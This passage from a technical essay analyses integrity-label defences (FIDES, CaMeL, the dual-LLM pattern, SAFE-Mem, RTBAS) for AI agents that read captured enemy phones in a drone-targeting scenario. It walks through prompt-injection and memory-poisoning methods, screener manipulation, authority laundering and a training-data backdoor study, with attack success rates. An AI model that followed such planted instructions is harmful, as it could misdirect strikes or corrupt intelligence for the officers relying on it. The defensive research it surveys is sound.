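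How often planted instructions succeed depends as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment within 200 attempts. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. For Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser, VentureBeat reports that safeguards cut the success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios.

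Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but the true failure rate could still be high enough to matter at scale. If Anthropic's scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 2.3% per scenario. That limit may not hold for an enemy's files, because the scenarios were not sampled from them.

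An army with many files will also want a cheap model to read them. Anthropic's budget model, Claude Haiku 5.5, largely matches the company's frontier models at resisting adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It did worse than Anthropic's larger models on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in graphical computer use. The army could reduce that exposure by giving the agent text extracted from a phone instead of letting it operate the phone's screen.

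One of OpenAI's tests resembles an agent visiting an enemy forum. The company gave agents a browsing task and a simulated message board filled with instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions in 52% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In its discussion of Astra's alignment tests, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

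### What a low failure rate means for 100,000 hostile files

These results suggest an objection to Biba's no-read-down rule. If planted instructions almost never work, the army could adopt the ring policy and let the agent read everything and keep all its tools.

We can check this reply against OpenAI's internal tests, in which Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injection attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. An average attack therefore succeeded with probability p = 0.0021. If an agent reads N files, each containing one planted instruction that succeeds with probability p, the expected number of successes is Np. If the attacks are also independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

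| Files with planted instructions | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0021 | 0.21% |
| 100 | 0.21 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 88% |
| 100,000 | 210 | Almost 100% |

The reply is fairly strong in the first row. One planted message on the courier's phone has about a 1 in 500 chance of redirecting the agent, and an officer might accept that risk for a reconnaissance flight. The reply is much weaker in the last row, and 100,000 files is not a large number for an army. The Israeli military collected 65 million in about two months. Most captured files won't contain instructions for a language model, but if just 1 in 100 of the 100,000 did, the army would be in the third row, with an 88% chance that at least one would redirect the agent.

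The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful. If it held, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would give a 99.2% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts, but the figure for Opus 4.5 in published tests was 63.0%.

| Test | One attempt | Later figure if attempts were independent | Later figure as measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5, 10 attempts | 4.7% | 38.2% | 33.6% |
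| Opus 4.5, 100 attempts | 4.7% | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, 200 attempts | 17.8% | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, 15 attempts | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

A likely reason is that some scenarios are easy to attack and others very hard, so an attacker who has failed many times is probably facing a hard one. Successes among captured files would cluster in the same way. In the extreme case, an enemy puts the same text on every phone, and the agent either follows it every time or never does. The chance of at least one success is then only 0.21%, but if the agent follows the text once, it does so all 100,000 times. The expected number of successes is still 210, because Np holds whether or not the attempts are independent.

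It does depend on p, which an enemy can influence. p would fall if he wrote worse attacks than OpenAI's automated attacker, and rise if he rehearsed against the same commercial model before planting anything. On a server he still controls, he could also watch what the agent does and revise his text between visits, much as attackers kept doing against PIPETTE.

Human analysts make mistakes too, perhaps more than 210 in 100,000 files, but a tired analyst's mistakes are more or less random, and most are harmless. With injections, the enemy chooses what each successful one makes the agent do. If the agent can nominate targets, he needs only one of the 210 to work at the right moment.

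To keep the chance of any success across 100,000 hostile files below 1%, the success rate per file, p, would have to be about one in ten million, assuming each attack succeeds or fails independently. That is roughly 20,000 times lower than the rate OpenAI measured, and a developer would need to run about 30 million test attacks without a success to confirm it at 95% confidence. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

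Better training reduces the number of successful injections, perhaps from thousands to 210, and integrity labels limit what those 210 can do. Under the low-water-mark policy, the agent drops to level 0 when it opens the first captured file, so none of the 210 can task a drone or nominate a target, provided that ordinary software outside the model enforces the level. They can still corrupt translations and case notes, and the message that hides the garage would work as well as before.

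## Tracking integrity through an agent's context, memory and sub-agents

To hold a lowered agent to level 0, the software around the model has to compute the agent's level itself, because an enemy's text could change any level the model reported. The software assembled the context, so it can record every piece of text in it and where each piece came from. It can't observe which sentences influenced a particular output.

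### How FIDES computes a label

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels every message in an agent's context. The context takes the least trusted label of anything in it. In Biba's notation, for messages m₁ to mₙ:

il(context) = min(il(m₁), …, il(mₙ))

Anything the model writes gets the level of the context it worked from. When a tool runs, its result gets the lowest level among the data it read, the call itself and the values in the call:

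il(result) = min(il(data), il(call), il(values))

Costa and colleagues reverse Biba's scale, putting trusted information at the bottom and untrusted information at the top. The context takes the highest label in it, which has the same effect as Biba's low-water mark. Reversing the scale lets one diagram cover both integrity and secrecy, with trusted public information at the bottom, untrusted secret information at the top, and information flowing only upward.

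The workshop agent's session would look like this.

| Step | Message | Its level | Context afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The officer's order | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | The agent's call to look up the phone's owner | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | The vetted database's reply, which lists him as a courier | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | The agent's call to open the phone's messages | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | The message with the grid square | 0 | 0 |
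| 6 | The agent's call to look up the garage in the vetted database | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | The vetted database's reply | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | The agent's call to send a drone | 0 | Call refused, because the tool requires 2 |

The replies at steps 3 and 7 come from the same database, but the reply at step 7 gets level 0 because the courier's message influenced which record the agent asked for, even though Army staff wrote that record. An enemy could use this influence to steer the agent to a genuine entry about someone else's garage.

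Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announces an experimental version of FIDES in the company's Agent Framework. Its worked example treats such a reply differently. An agent that has already read a malicious bug report opens a private file, and the contents come back labelled as trusted. The label has no effect on that agent, because its context is already untrusted, but it would matter if other software copied the reply and its label into a second agent's context.

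In another version that Costa and colleagues describe, each label lists everyone who could have written the information, and combining two pieces of information combines their lists. After step 5, the context's label would include the courier and everyone who had texted him. An officer could then see whose text had made the agent lose its drone, which he couldn't learn from a label of 0.

### Why the level does not recover

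Adding a message to the context can only lower the minimum integrity level or leave it unchanged. The courier's message stays in the context and can still influence the fiftieth tool call.

Deleting the courier's message isn't enough to restore the agent's level, because the messages the agent wrote after reading it may repeat the grid square or an instruction that came with it. The software would have to delete everything from step 5 onwards. That would return the agent to level 2, but the agent would lose everything it learned after step 4.

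Microsoft lists as a limitation of its release that the rest of a run stays untrusted unless someone explicitly drops the untrusted content. The company is considering labels that decay as software condenses the context. An army would find that hard to justify, because a planted instruction doesn't become safer with age. But leaving the labels in place considerably reduces what an agent can do. With the rules enforced, Costa and colleagues' basic agent completed 37.0% of its office tasks, down from 75.0%.

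Operating systems have had the same problem. LOMAC, a low-water-mark system for Linux and FreeBSD, lowers a running program's integrity level when it reads a less trusted file, and the program can then lock itself out of its own files. For example, a mail program that opens its settings file and then reads a message from the internet falls to the message's level and can no longer save the settings. Security engineers call this self-revocation. The workshop agent would lock itself out in the same way if it started an entry in the shared intelligence database at level 2 and read the phone before finishing it. It could then neither complete nor delete the partial entry.

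On an ordinary computer, self-revocation often does limited damage because many programs run for a second and exit, and the next one starts at its full integrity level. An agent keeps one context for a whole task, so a single read can make it lose hours of work.

### Fresh sessions and sub-agents

An army can imitate those short programs by splitting a task into several sessions. The agent then has to work in the right order, finishing the database entry about the courier before it opens his phone, and it should avoid reading anything it doesn't need. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, an agent listed all the channels in a messaging workspace although the user had already named the right one. The unnecessary read lowered the agent's integrity, and it failed the task.

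The main agent can also start sub-agents, each with its own context, to do parts of the task. If the army captures ten phones, the main agent could assign one sub-agent to each. Every sub-agent falls to level 0, but an instruction planted on one phone can't affect the translation of the other nine. The main agent keeps its level as long as it doesn't read what the sub-agents write.

This works well for translations that go straight to a human analyst. It doesn't help with the drone, because the main agent needs the grid square, and the reply that contains it is at level 0.

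### Counting only what influenced the output

Some of the untrusted text in a context may have had no bearing on what the agent did next. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose counting only the documents that mattered. With ranked levels like the army's, their method works as follows:

1. The model answers from the full context.
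2. The software removes the least trusted documents and measures how well the model still predicts that answer.
3. If the prediction gets worse by no more than a set tolerance, λ, the software removes the next level as well and measures again.
4. The model writes a new answer from the smallest context that passed. The software discards the old answer and gives the new one that context's label.

The measure is perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text predictable. If the model gives the pieces of an answer the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

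perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A smaller context passes if perplexity(smaller) − perplexity(full) ≤ λ.

Suppose the agent answers that the phone's owner is a courier. The model gives each word of the answer a probability of 0.9 with the phone's messages in the context and 0.8 without them (these numbers are invented). Removing the messages raises perplexity from 1.11 to 1.25, an increase within the tolerance of 0.2 that Siddiqui and colleagues used in their agent tests. The vetted database was enough to support the answer, so the agent can give it at level 2.

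Without the phone, however, the model might give each digit of the grid square a probability of 0.1, for a perplexity of 10, so the answer stays at level 0. Influence tracking recovers a higher integrity level only when the agent didn't need the untrusted material, and the drone order does need it.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2, a model family from 2023. A better label was possible for 20 of the 40 agent conversations in one test and for 647 of the 3,465 questions in another, which asked about pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles.

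| Test | Model size (parameters) | Better label found, where possible | Raised labels that were too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent conversations | 7 billion | 85% | 5.6% |
| Agent conversations | 70 billion | 95% | 9.5% |
| News articles | 7 billion | 57% | 23% |
| News articles | 70 billion | 39% | 19% |

Asking the model which documents it had used did worse on the agent conversations. This method found the better label in 45% of cases with the small model and 80% with the large one. On a harder test, where each question came with 14 separately labelled documents, it gave exactly the right answer at most 13% of the time, compared with 86% for the perplexity method.

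In *RTBAS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a screener to pick out the parts of the context that matter for the model's next step before the model answers. The software gives the step the lowest level among those parts and hides everything below that level from the model. They built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the context and identifies the parts that matter. The other is a small trained network that uses attention scores, which indicate how strongly each part of a text affects a model's output.

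On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, RTBAS blocked every attack that violated its policy. Under attack, it reduced task completion by less than 1% with the model as screener and by 3% with the attention network. Without attacks, it reduced completion by 10% and 7.4%. Agents did much worse on the messaging tasks, which often involve reading an untrusted website and acting on it, completing only 22% with the model as screener and 33% with the network. On the banking tasks, the model screener also raised the average running time from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds and more than doubled the cost.

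### What is lost when a model judges influence

A screener will sometimes call an important document irrelevant. Both systems produce the final answer without the excluded documents, so this mistake makes the answer less accurate, but an enemy's words in those documents still can't reach the model that writes the answer. If the software instead kept the original answer and raised its label, each such mistake could send out an enemy's text with a high integrity label, and the error rates in the table would be rates of security failure.

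However, the enemy can influence what else is hidden from the model. Suppose a partner's report, at level 1, warns that a clinic has opened next to the courier's registered address. Text planted on the phone leads the screener to judge the report irrelevant. The screener chooses level 2, so the software hides both the report and the phone. The agent then writes in the shared intelligence database that nothing sensitive is near the address. Everything the agent read was at level 2 or above, but an enemy had influenced which material it saw.

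Siddiqui and colleagues warn that an enemy could also add distracting material that keeps the software from finding a better label. The agent would then stay at level 0 when it could have worked at level 2, which would make it less useful without breaching integrity.

The two papers disagree about how many extra model calls Siddiqui's method needs. Zhong and colleagues estimate 16 to 64 with four to six labels. That estimate would apply to labels that don't form a single ranking, because the software may have to test many combinations. The army's four levels are ranked, so the software needs at most three tests and one new answer.

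Some researchers want to replace the yes-or-no judgement with a measurement. DAPLab's *Information Flow Control* (2026), from Columbia University, presents Geometric Information Flow, a method that estimates how strongly a piece of text influences a model. An army would still have to decide how much influence is too much. For a grid square, the safe limit is close to zero, because changing one digit can move the drone by kilometres.

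### Summaries and stored memory

When a long session fills the context, software often has the model write a summary to replace the older messages. A summary written after step 5 is entirely at level 0, even the sentence that restates the officer's order. The model wrote that sentence with the courier's text in its context and may have changed "find the workshop" into "confirm the workshop at this grid square". The software can avoid this by keeping the order word for word outside the summary, with its own label.

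Stored memory can cause the same problem in later sessions. Suppose another officer starts a new agent a week later, and it searches the case notes for the courier. If the notes kept their labels, the agent falls to level 0 when it reads them. If the software labels the notes as the army's own work, the agent receives the grid square as level 2 or 3 information and can still send the drone. Researchers call this authority laundering, because the stored claim now has more authority than its source had.

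*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum rule to memory. The system splits what an agent reads into single claims and gives each one the lowest authority among the sources present when the model extracted it. It applies the same rule to the agent's own answers when it stores them. A claim from a web page, however it's worded, counts only as a description of what the page says, so the system doesn't retrieve it when a later request needs a preference, a rule or a permission. Only a user's explicit request to remember something can raise a claim's authority.

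They tested SAFE-Mem on MPBench, a set of memory-poisoning attacks by Dash and others. An attack succeeds if the agent endorses or acts on the planted memory in a later answer. The table compares SAFE-Mem with TMA-NM, a defence that withholds everything derived from outside text. Recall is the share of users' own requests to remember something for which the agent later gave a correct answer.

| Defence | Attack success, GPT-5.6-terra | Recall, GPT-5.6-terra | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Recall, GPT-4o-mini |
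| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.7% | 75.9% | 49.8% | 79.5% |
| TMA-NM | 2.7% | 9.6% | 2.4% | 9.6% |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 86.3% | 6.2% | 85.9% |

SAFE-Mem stored the planted memory in 38.0% of the attacks on GPT-5.6-terra, but retrieved it for the attacker's chosen question in only 1.1%. This suits intelligence work, where analysts need to keep an enemy's claims on file and look them up.

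Repeating a claim didn't help attackers much against SAFE-Mem either. A rival defence, A-MemGuard, checks whether memories agree with one another. With five paraphrased copies of a planted claim, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 68.1% of the time against A-MemGuard and no more than 7.5% against SAFE-Mem. An enemy who can put the same story on several phones could exploit a defence that relies on agreement.

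Attackers can also use ordinary questions to an agent to poison a memory that several users share. MINJA, an attack by Dong and others, does this to an agent that answers questions about patient records, so that a later user's question retrieves the wrong patient's data. Under SAFE-Mem, the agent still drafted code for the wrong patient in 72.4% of cases, but the check on its tool calls stopped all of that code from running. The check depends on a record of whose authority backs each memory, and when Li and colleagues removed this record, 44.4% of the attacks ran.

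### Messages between agents

Biba's invocation rule forbids the lowered workshop agent from sending a request up to a second agent, at level 3, that controls the drones. Without the rule, the lowered agent could get its drone by asking the second agent.

The rule also stops a sub-agent that has fallen to level 0 from sending its answer back up to the main agent as a command. Under the low-water-mark policy, the main agent may read the answer as it would read a file, but it then also falls to level 0. If an agent framework inserts replies into the main agent's context, it should count each insertion as a read.

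A system can break the rule if it labels a message by who sent it rather than by the sender's current level. The workshop agent belongs to the army and started at level 3, but its messages drop to level 0 once it has read the phone. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar gap between tools, where one tool accepts sensitive or untrusted text and another later returns it with a clean label. They also warn that an agent that posts summaries of untrusted websites to a trusted channel could spread planted instructions like a virus.

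Narisetty and colleagues treat all output from other agents as untrusted. This is safe, but it prevents an agent that has read only orders and vetted databases from passing on its findings at level 2. Sending the agent's current level with each message solves this if the receiving software trusts the sender's labels. If a partner country's agent labels its message level 3, the army's software should lower the label to 1, the level the army gives to partner reports.

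### Who assigns the first label

Each of these calculations depends on someone assigning the initial labels correctly. Siddiqui and colleagues assume that these labels are right, and Zhong and colleagues call assigning them an open problem. In practice, the developer who connects a tool to the agent usually assigns them. For the workshop, that is the person who connects the software that extracts data from phones.

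That developer can label each field separately. The inventory number and the date of extraction come from the army, so they could be at level 2. The messages belong at level 0, and so do the times they were sent, because the phone's owner could have changed its clock.

A developer may also forget to label a tool. Microsoft's May 2026 release treats an unlabelled tool's output as trusted and public, though the company has asked developers whether to adopt a stricter default. RTBAS also treats unlabelled text as trusted and public, while Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving unlabelled documents the most restrictive label.

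The stricter default, which treats anything unlabelled as untrusted, is much better for an army. If the army's own database is missing a label, the agent loses the use of its drone after reading it, and someone will complain on the first day and fix the label. Under the looser default, an agent can read the enemy's messages through an unlabelled phone reader, stay at level 3 and nominate a target without anyone noticing the mistake.

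Even if every tool is labelled correctly, the officer's own message can contain untrusted text. He might copy a text from the phone and paste it into his order with the words "find this garage". The software then labels the whole order level 3, including any instruction hidden in the pasted text. The same gap appeared in one of the RTBAS tests, where the system didn't track an injection in text labelled as the user's own. The army's software could record where copied text came from and keep the source's label when the officer pastes it. This wouldn't work for text that he retypes from a printout.

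### Whether the model itself starts out lowered

Strictly, every agent would start at level 0 because its model was trained on public web text. Costa and colleagues avoid this by assuming the model is trusted. Without some such assumption, the agent could never use a tool above level 0, and tracking what it reads would be pointless.

The assumption is weaker than it may seem. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish whenever they saw a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. An attacker therefore may not need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be an enormous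 amount of text for a large model. But producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and the experiment didn't establish that so few documents could teach a much larger model to misuse a drone.

Integrity labels would still contain some of these attacks. If an enemy puts the trigger phrase on a captured phone, the agent drops to level 0 when it reads it, so it can't send the drone even if the trigger makes it try. The labels fail if the trigger is something the officer would write himself, such as the name of a town, because the agent then reads it in a level-3 order and keeps all its tools. A fresh session doesn't help, and neither do sub-agents that run on the same model.

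An army takes a larger risk if it trains a model on captured or intercepted material, as Israel's Unit 8200 did with Palestinian conversations. The people under surveillance produced much of that model's training data, and some may have suspected that someone was listening. It is hard to justify starting an agent built on such a model above level 0.

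## Keeping the planning model away from the material

When the workshop agent hands the phone to a sub-agent, the agent keeps its integrity level only until it reads the sub-agent's reply. It could keep that level for the whole task if ordinary software carried the reply to the next tool and the agent never read it. Several systems now work this way, with a planning model that chooses each tool call without seeing the material and a second model, the quarantined reader, that reads the material but has no tools.

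### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this split for assistants that read their users' email. He assumes that text in an email could turn the reader hostile at any moment. Between the two models sits a controller, an ordinary program that runs the tools and stores their results under variable names. If the officer wants a translation of the courier's messages, the pattern works like this:

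1. The planning model reads the officer's order and asks the controller to extract the messages.
2. The controller stores them as MESSAGES and tells the planning model only that name.
3. The planning model asks for a translation of MESSAGES.
4. The controller gives the reader the actual text and stores its answer as TRANSLATION.
5. The planning model asks the controller to display TRANSLATION, and the text appears on the officer's screen.

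The planning model has read an order and two variable names, so it is still at level 3. An instruction planted on the phone can spoil the translation, but it can't reach a model that has tools.

Willison lets the reader's answer reach the planning model only if the reader has to choose from a fixed list of categories and the controller has checked that the answer is on the list. A freer answer could carry a planted instruction, so it must never reach the planning model, even after several other models have processed it. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and worse to use. One programming mistake that lets untrusted text through to the planning model would undo the protection.

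The planning model obeys Biba's no-read-down rule, but the controller may break it. If the controller copies a grid square from the phone into a drone order, it reads at level 0 and writes at level 2, which the strict policy forbids. Letting the controller do this is easier to defend than letting a language model do it under the ring policy, because the controller copies text without interpreting it and an engineer can check the copying code. That check can't establish whether the grid square is genuine.

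### CaMeL

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) relays an example from researchers at Google DeepMind that shows why that gap matters. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planning model correctly plans to find the address, fetch the document and send it. But an attacker who has planted text in the notes can make the reader return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

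The researchers' remedy is CaMeL. Its planning model writes a whole program, in a restricted version of the Python language, before any tool has read untrusted data. For the workshop, the program might look like this (the function names are invented):

```
messages = open_messages(phone)
place = reader("Where is the workshop?", messages, answer=grid_square)
task_drone(location=place)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values each variable came from, so it can trace `place` to the phone. It checks the army's rules before each tool call. If the drone tool needs a location at level 2, the interpreter blocks the third line or prompts the officer to approve it.

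Extracting a grid square is easier than planning, so a smaller model can serve as the reader. An army could run that model on its own computers and rent a stronger one for planning. The company that supplies the planning model would then never see the phone's contents, but it would still see the officer's order, which may be just as secret.

CaMeL's developers concede that someone has to write and maintain the security rules. They also warn that users get tired when they must approve many actions, and Willison fears that such users end up approving everything.

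### FIDES

In Microsoft's FIDES, the planning model chooses one call at a time, so it doesn't need a complete program at the start. The labels work like a low-water mark, and the software hides a result only if reading it would lower the model's level. With the army's four levels, the software would at first hide even the vetted database's reply, because the reply is at level 2 and the model is at level 3. The model could open the reply, drop to level 2 and still use the drone.

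The planning model can also put a question to the reader and fix the form of the answer in advance, for example as yes or no. Software then forces the reader's output into that form. In the workshop:

1. The planning model asks for the phone's messages and receives a variable name.
2. It asks the reader whether any message gives the workshop's location, with yes or no as the only possible answers.
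3. It opens the answer, which is yes.
4. It asks the reader to extract the location as a grid square, which stays hidden in a second variable.
5. It calls the drone tool with that variable, and the software fills in the grid square.

At step 3 the planning model reads an answer that came from the phone. Its label then records that the source was untrusted and that the answer could only be yes or no. Costa and colleagues let a policy accept such an answer because it carries a single bit. At step 5 the call and the location have separate labels, so a policy can require both to be trusted or only the call.

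### Which intelligence tasks have a fixed plan

Costa and colleagues sort tasks by whether the planning model needs to see any results. A task is data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it, whatever the data contain. Let D be the set of all possible states of the data, and let S(d) be the set of call sequences, each ending in a response, that solve the task when the data are in state d. The task is data-independent if

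⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D.

A task is data-dependent if no single sequence works in every case. The final response may contain a variable name, so "Here is the translation: TRANSLATION" counts as the same response for every phone.

Translating everything on a phone takes three calls. The first extracts the messages, the second gives them to the reader, and the third saves the result in the case notes. The same calls work whether the phone holds no messages or 40,000. Following a lead in one of the messages is data-dependent, because the agent can't know which call to make until something has read the message.

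The planning model can handle some data-dependent tasks without reading the material. For example, an officer might order a search for photographs only if a message mentions a garage. A single fixed sequence of steps can't cover both cases, but a program can contain a branch for each, and the reader's yes or no selects one. CaMeL's restricted Python supports such branches. Tasks are harder when nobody can list the possible next steps in advance.

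| Task | One sequence for all data? | Can the planning model write the program in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy a phone's files to an archive | Yes | Yes |
| Translate every message into the case notes | Yes, with a reader | Yes |
| Search for photographs if a message mentions a garage | No | Yes, with a branch |
| Send each message to one of five analysts by topic | No | Yes, with branches |
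| Follow whatever lead the third message gives | No | No |

In the workshop case, the officer's order is enough to plan the first few steps: open the phone, ask for a location, and search public channels for photographs of it. The plan first depends on the phone's contents when the agent has to know whether they include a location, and a branch in the plan can handle that.

Suppose the message gives no grid square and says only "same place as the wedding". The agent has to work out whose wedding it was, perhaps from the phone's photographs or a cousin's public posts. A planning model that had seen only the order would not have included that step. Either the planning model reads the message and falls to level 0, or the officer reads it and gives a new order to look for the wedding. The second option keeps the agent at level 3, but it takes up the officer's time and again relies on a person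 to move information from a lower level to a higher one.

Most of the documented military uses, such as translating and summarising, belong in the upper rows of the table, but much of the work in an investigation belongs in the last row.

### Results on office tasks

The *AgentDojo* (2024) benchmark contains 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. Costa and colleagues used it to compare FIDES with a basic agent that reads every result directly. The comparison figures are for runs without attacks.

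| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, basic, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o, basic, rules enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| o1, basic, no rules | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| o1, basic, rules enforced | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| o1, FIDES, rules enforced | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

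With the rules enforced, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1, a reasoning model. FIDES did worse on travel tasks because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, while the basic agent lost little from the rules, which let an agent use many travel tools after reading untrusted text. Both models are old now, and newer ones would probably handle variables better. Better handling won't help with the many banking tasks that tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, because the rules are meant to stop that. The extra questions to the reader also add time and cost, which Costa and colleagues had not tried to reduce.

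In the attack tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent without rules. Against FIDES without rules, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped its planning model from opening hidden results. No attacks succeeded against a stricter version that couldn't open variables or question a reader, but it finished only 38.1% of the messaging tasks. With the rules on, Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks against any of the three.

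Those rules were more lenient than the army's would be. For several important tools, including the one that sends money, they checked only the label of the call, not the labels of its arguments. Under the same rules, the workshop's drone would fly to any grid square that the reader found on the phone.

Hiding data can also lead a planning model to guess. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted, but left the amounts and dates visible. The agent decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The benchmark scored this as a success. Such guessing would be much less acceptable in intelligence work, where an agent might judge messages by their length and time of sending.

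Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, independently reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with three runs of each. Without its policy checks, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 18 with either model. The sample is small, with margins of error above 20 percentage points, but the drop is large. CaMeL kept the planning model separate from the model that reads the material in both conditions, so the checks on where values came from must account for most of the drop.

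Other designs also complete fewer tasks when their security policies are on. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard, the system built for *Language-Based Agent Control*, completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

### Tasks that change as they run

AgentDojo is a fairly easy test for a fixed plan. About 20 of its 97 tasks are data-dependent, based on the shares that Costa and colleagues give. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 that force an agent to change its plan. The difference is probably due to tasks whose branches a planning model could foresee. For instance, when a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a named file, the agent can predict from the request alone that it will read the file and then send money.

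AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, managing code on GitHub, and daily life, all of which require replanning. For example, an agent might find at checkout that it has to log in, and then that the shop has emailed it a one-time code. The average task takes 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Every task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, so an agent that ignores all instructions in what it reads will fail.

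Li and colleagues tested CaMeL alongside three other defences that restrict an agent's actions. Tool Filter selects the tools the request will need at the start and removes the rest. Progent updates permissions as the agent works. DRIFT starts with a plan but allows departures that pass a second check.

| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
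| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 37.8% | 20.6% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 1.7% | 4.2% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

CaMeL also scored zero with the other two models in the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.3. Li and colleagues attribute this to its fixed program, which can't adapt when a new step appears partway through a task. Its perfect security score means little here because an agent that finishes no tasks gives an attacker little to exploit.

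CaMeL's score of zero may still understate its ability. *AutoDojo* (2026), another study of prompt injection defences, left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL would need extensive policies written for each group of tasks. Li and colleagues also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, whereas CaMeL can ask the user when a rule blocks a call. A stronger planning model could also foresee more branches. These changes would not help much with the "same place as the wedding" case.

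DRIFT's results suggest that an agent can recover some of the lost work if it is allowed to revise its plan, though some attacks then get through. Li and colleagues did not test FIDES, but it should handle an unexpected login page better than CaMeL because it plans one call at a time. To follow an unexpected instruction, however, its planning model would have to open the untrusted text containing that instruction, and its integrity level would then drop.

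### What these benchmarks leave out

AgentDyn limits attackers to places that an outsider could plausibly reach. For example, it plants an instruction in an advertisement on a web page that belongs to a woman named Dora, because Li and colleagues reason that she wouldn't sabotage her own site. But the owner of a captured phone might well sabotage it, and he could have written every message on it for one particular army's agent. AgentDyn's attacks, by contrast, avoid details about individual users.

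The benchmarks also test mostly text. AgentDojo lists agents that process images as a future extension, but captured phones contain many photographs, and the workshop agent needs one to confirm the garage.

Scoring is another problem. Costa and colleagues don't count an attack that changes only the wording of an answer, such as one that makes a travel assistant praise a certain hotel, because it neither redirects the agent nor leaks a secret. But in intelligence work the wording is often the whole product. Their scoring would not count an attack that made the reader leave the garage out of its summary, even though the attack would have done everything the enemy wanted.

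Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so they tested FIDES with labels that matched the attacks exactly. An army, however, has to label a captured phone's fields before it knows which of them the enemy has used.

### How the reader can still steer the agent

Garby and colleagues divided the banking benchmark's 144 combinations of task and attack into two groups. In 97 of them, the attacker needs a tool that the plan for the user's task would never call. If the user wants a summary of recent payments, for example, the plan contains no call that sends money, and an attacker can't add one. Keeping the planning model away from the material is usually enough to stop these attacks, even without labels.

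In the other 47, the plan may already include the tool the attacker wants. For example, if the user has asked for a payment, the attacker only has to change who receives it. The workshop has the same problem once the officer orders a flight to the place mentioned on the phone, because the agent will then call the drone tool without the enemy having to make it do so.

A badly chosen plan can move a task from the safer group to the more dangerous one. In two of the reruns without policy checks, attacks succeeded against CaMeL that its design should have stopped. The user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool and let the file's contents determine which branches ran. The model never saw the file and fixed the program in advance, but whoever wrote the file could still use the agent's tools. An officer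 who orders an agent to follow every lead on a phone may get a similar program.

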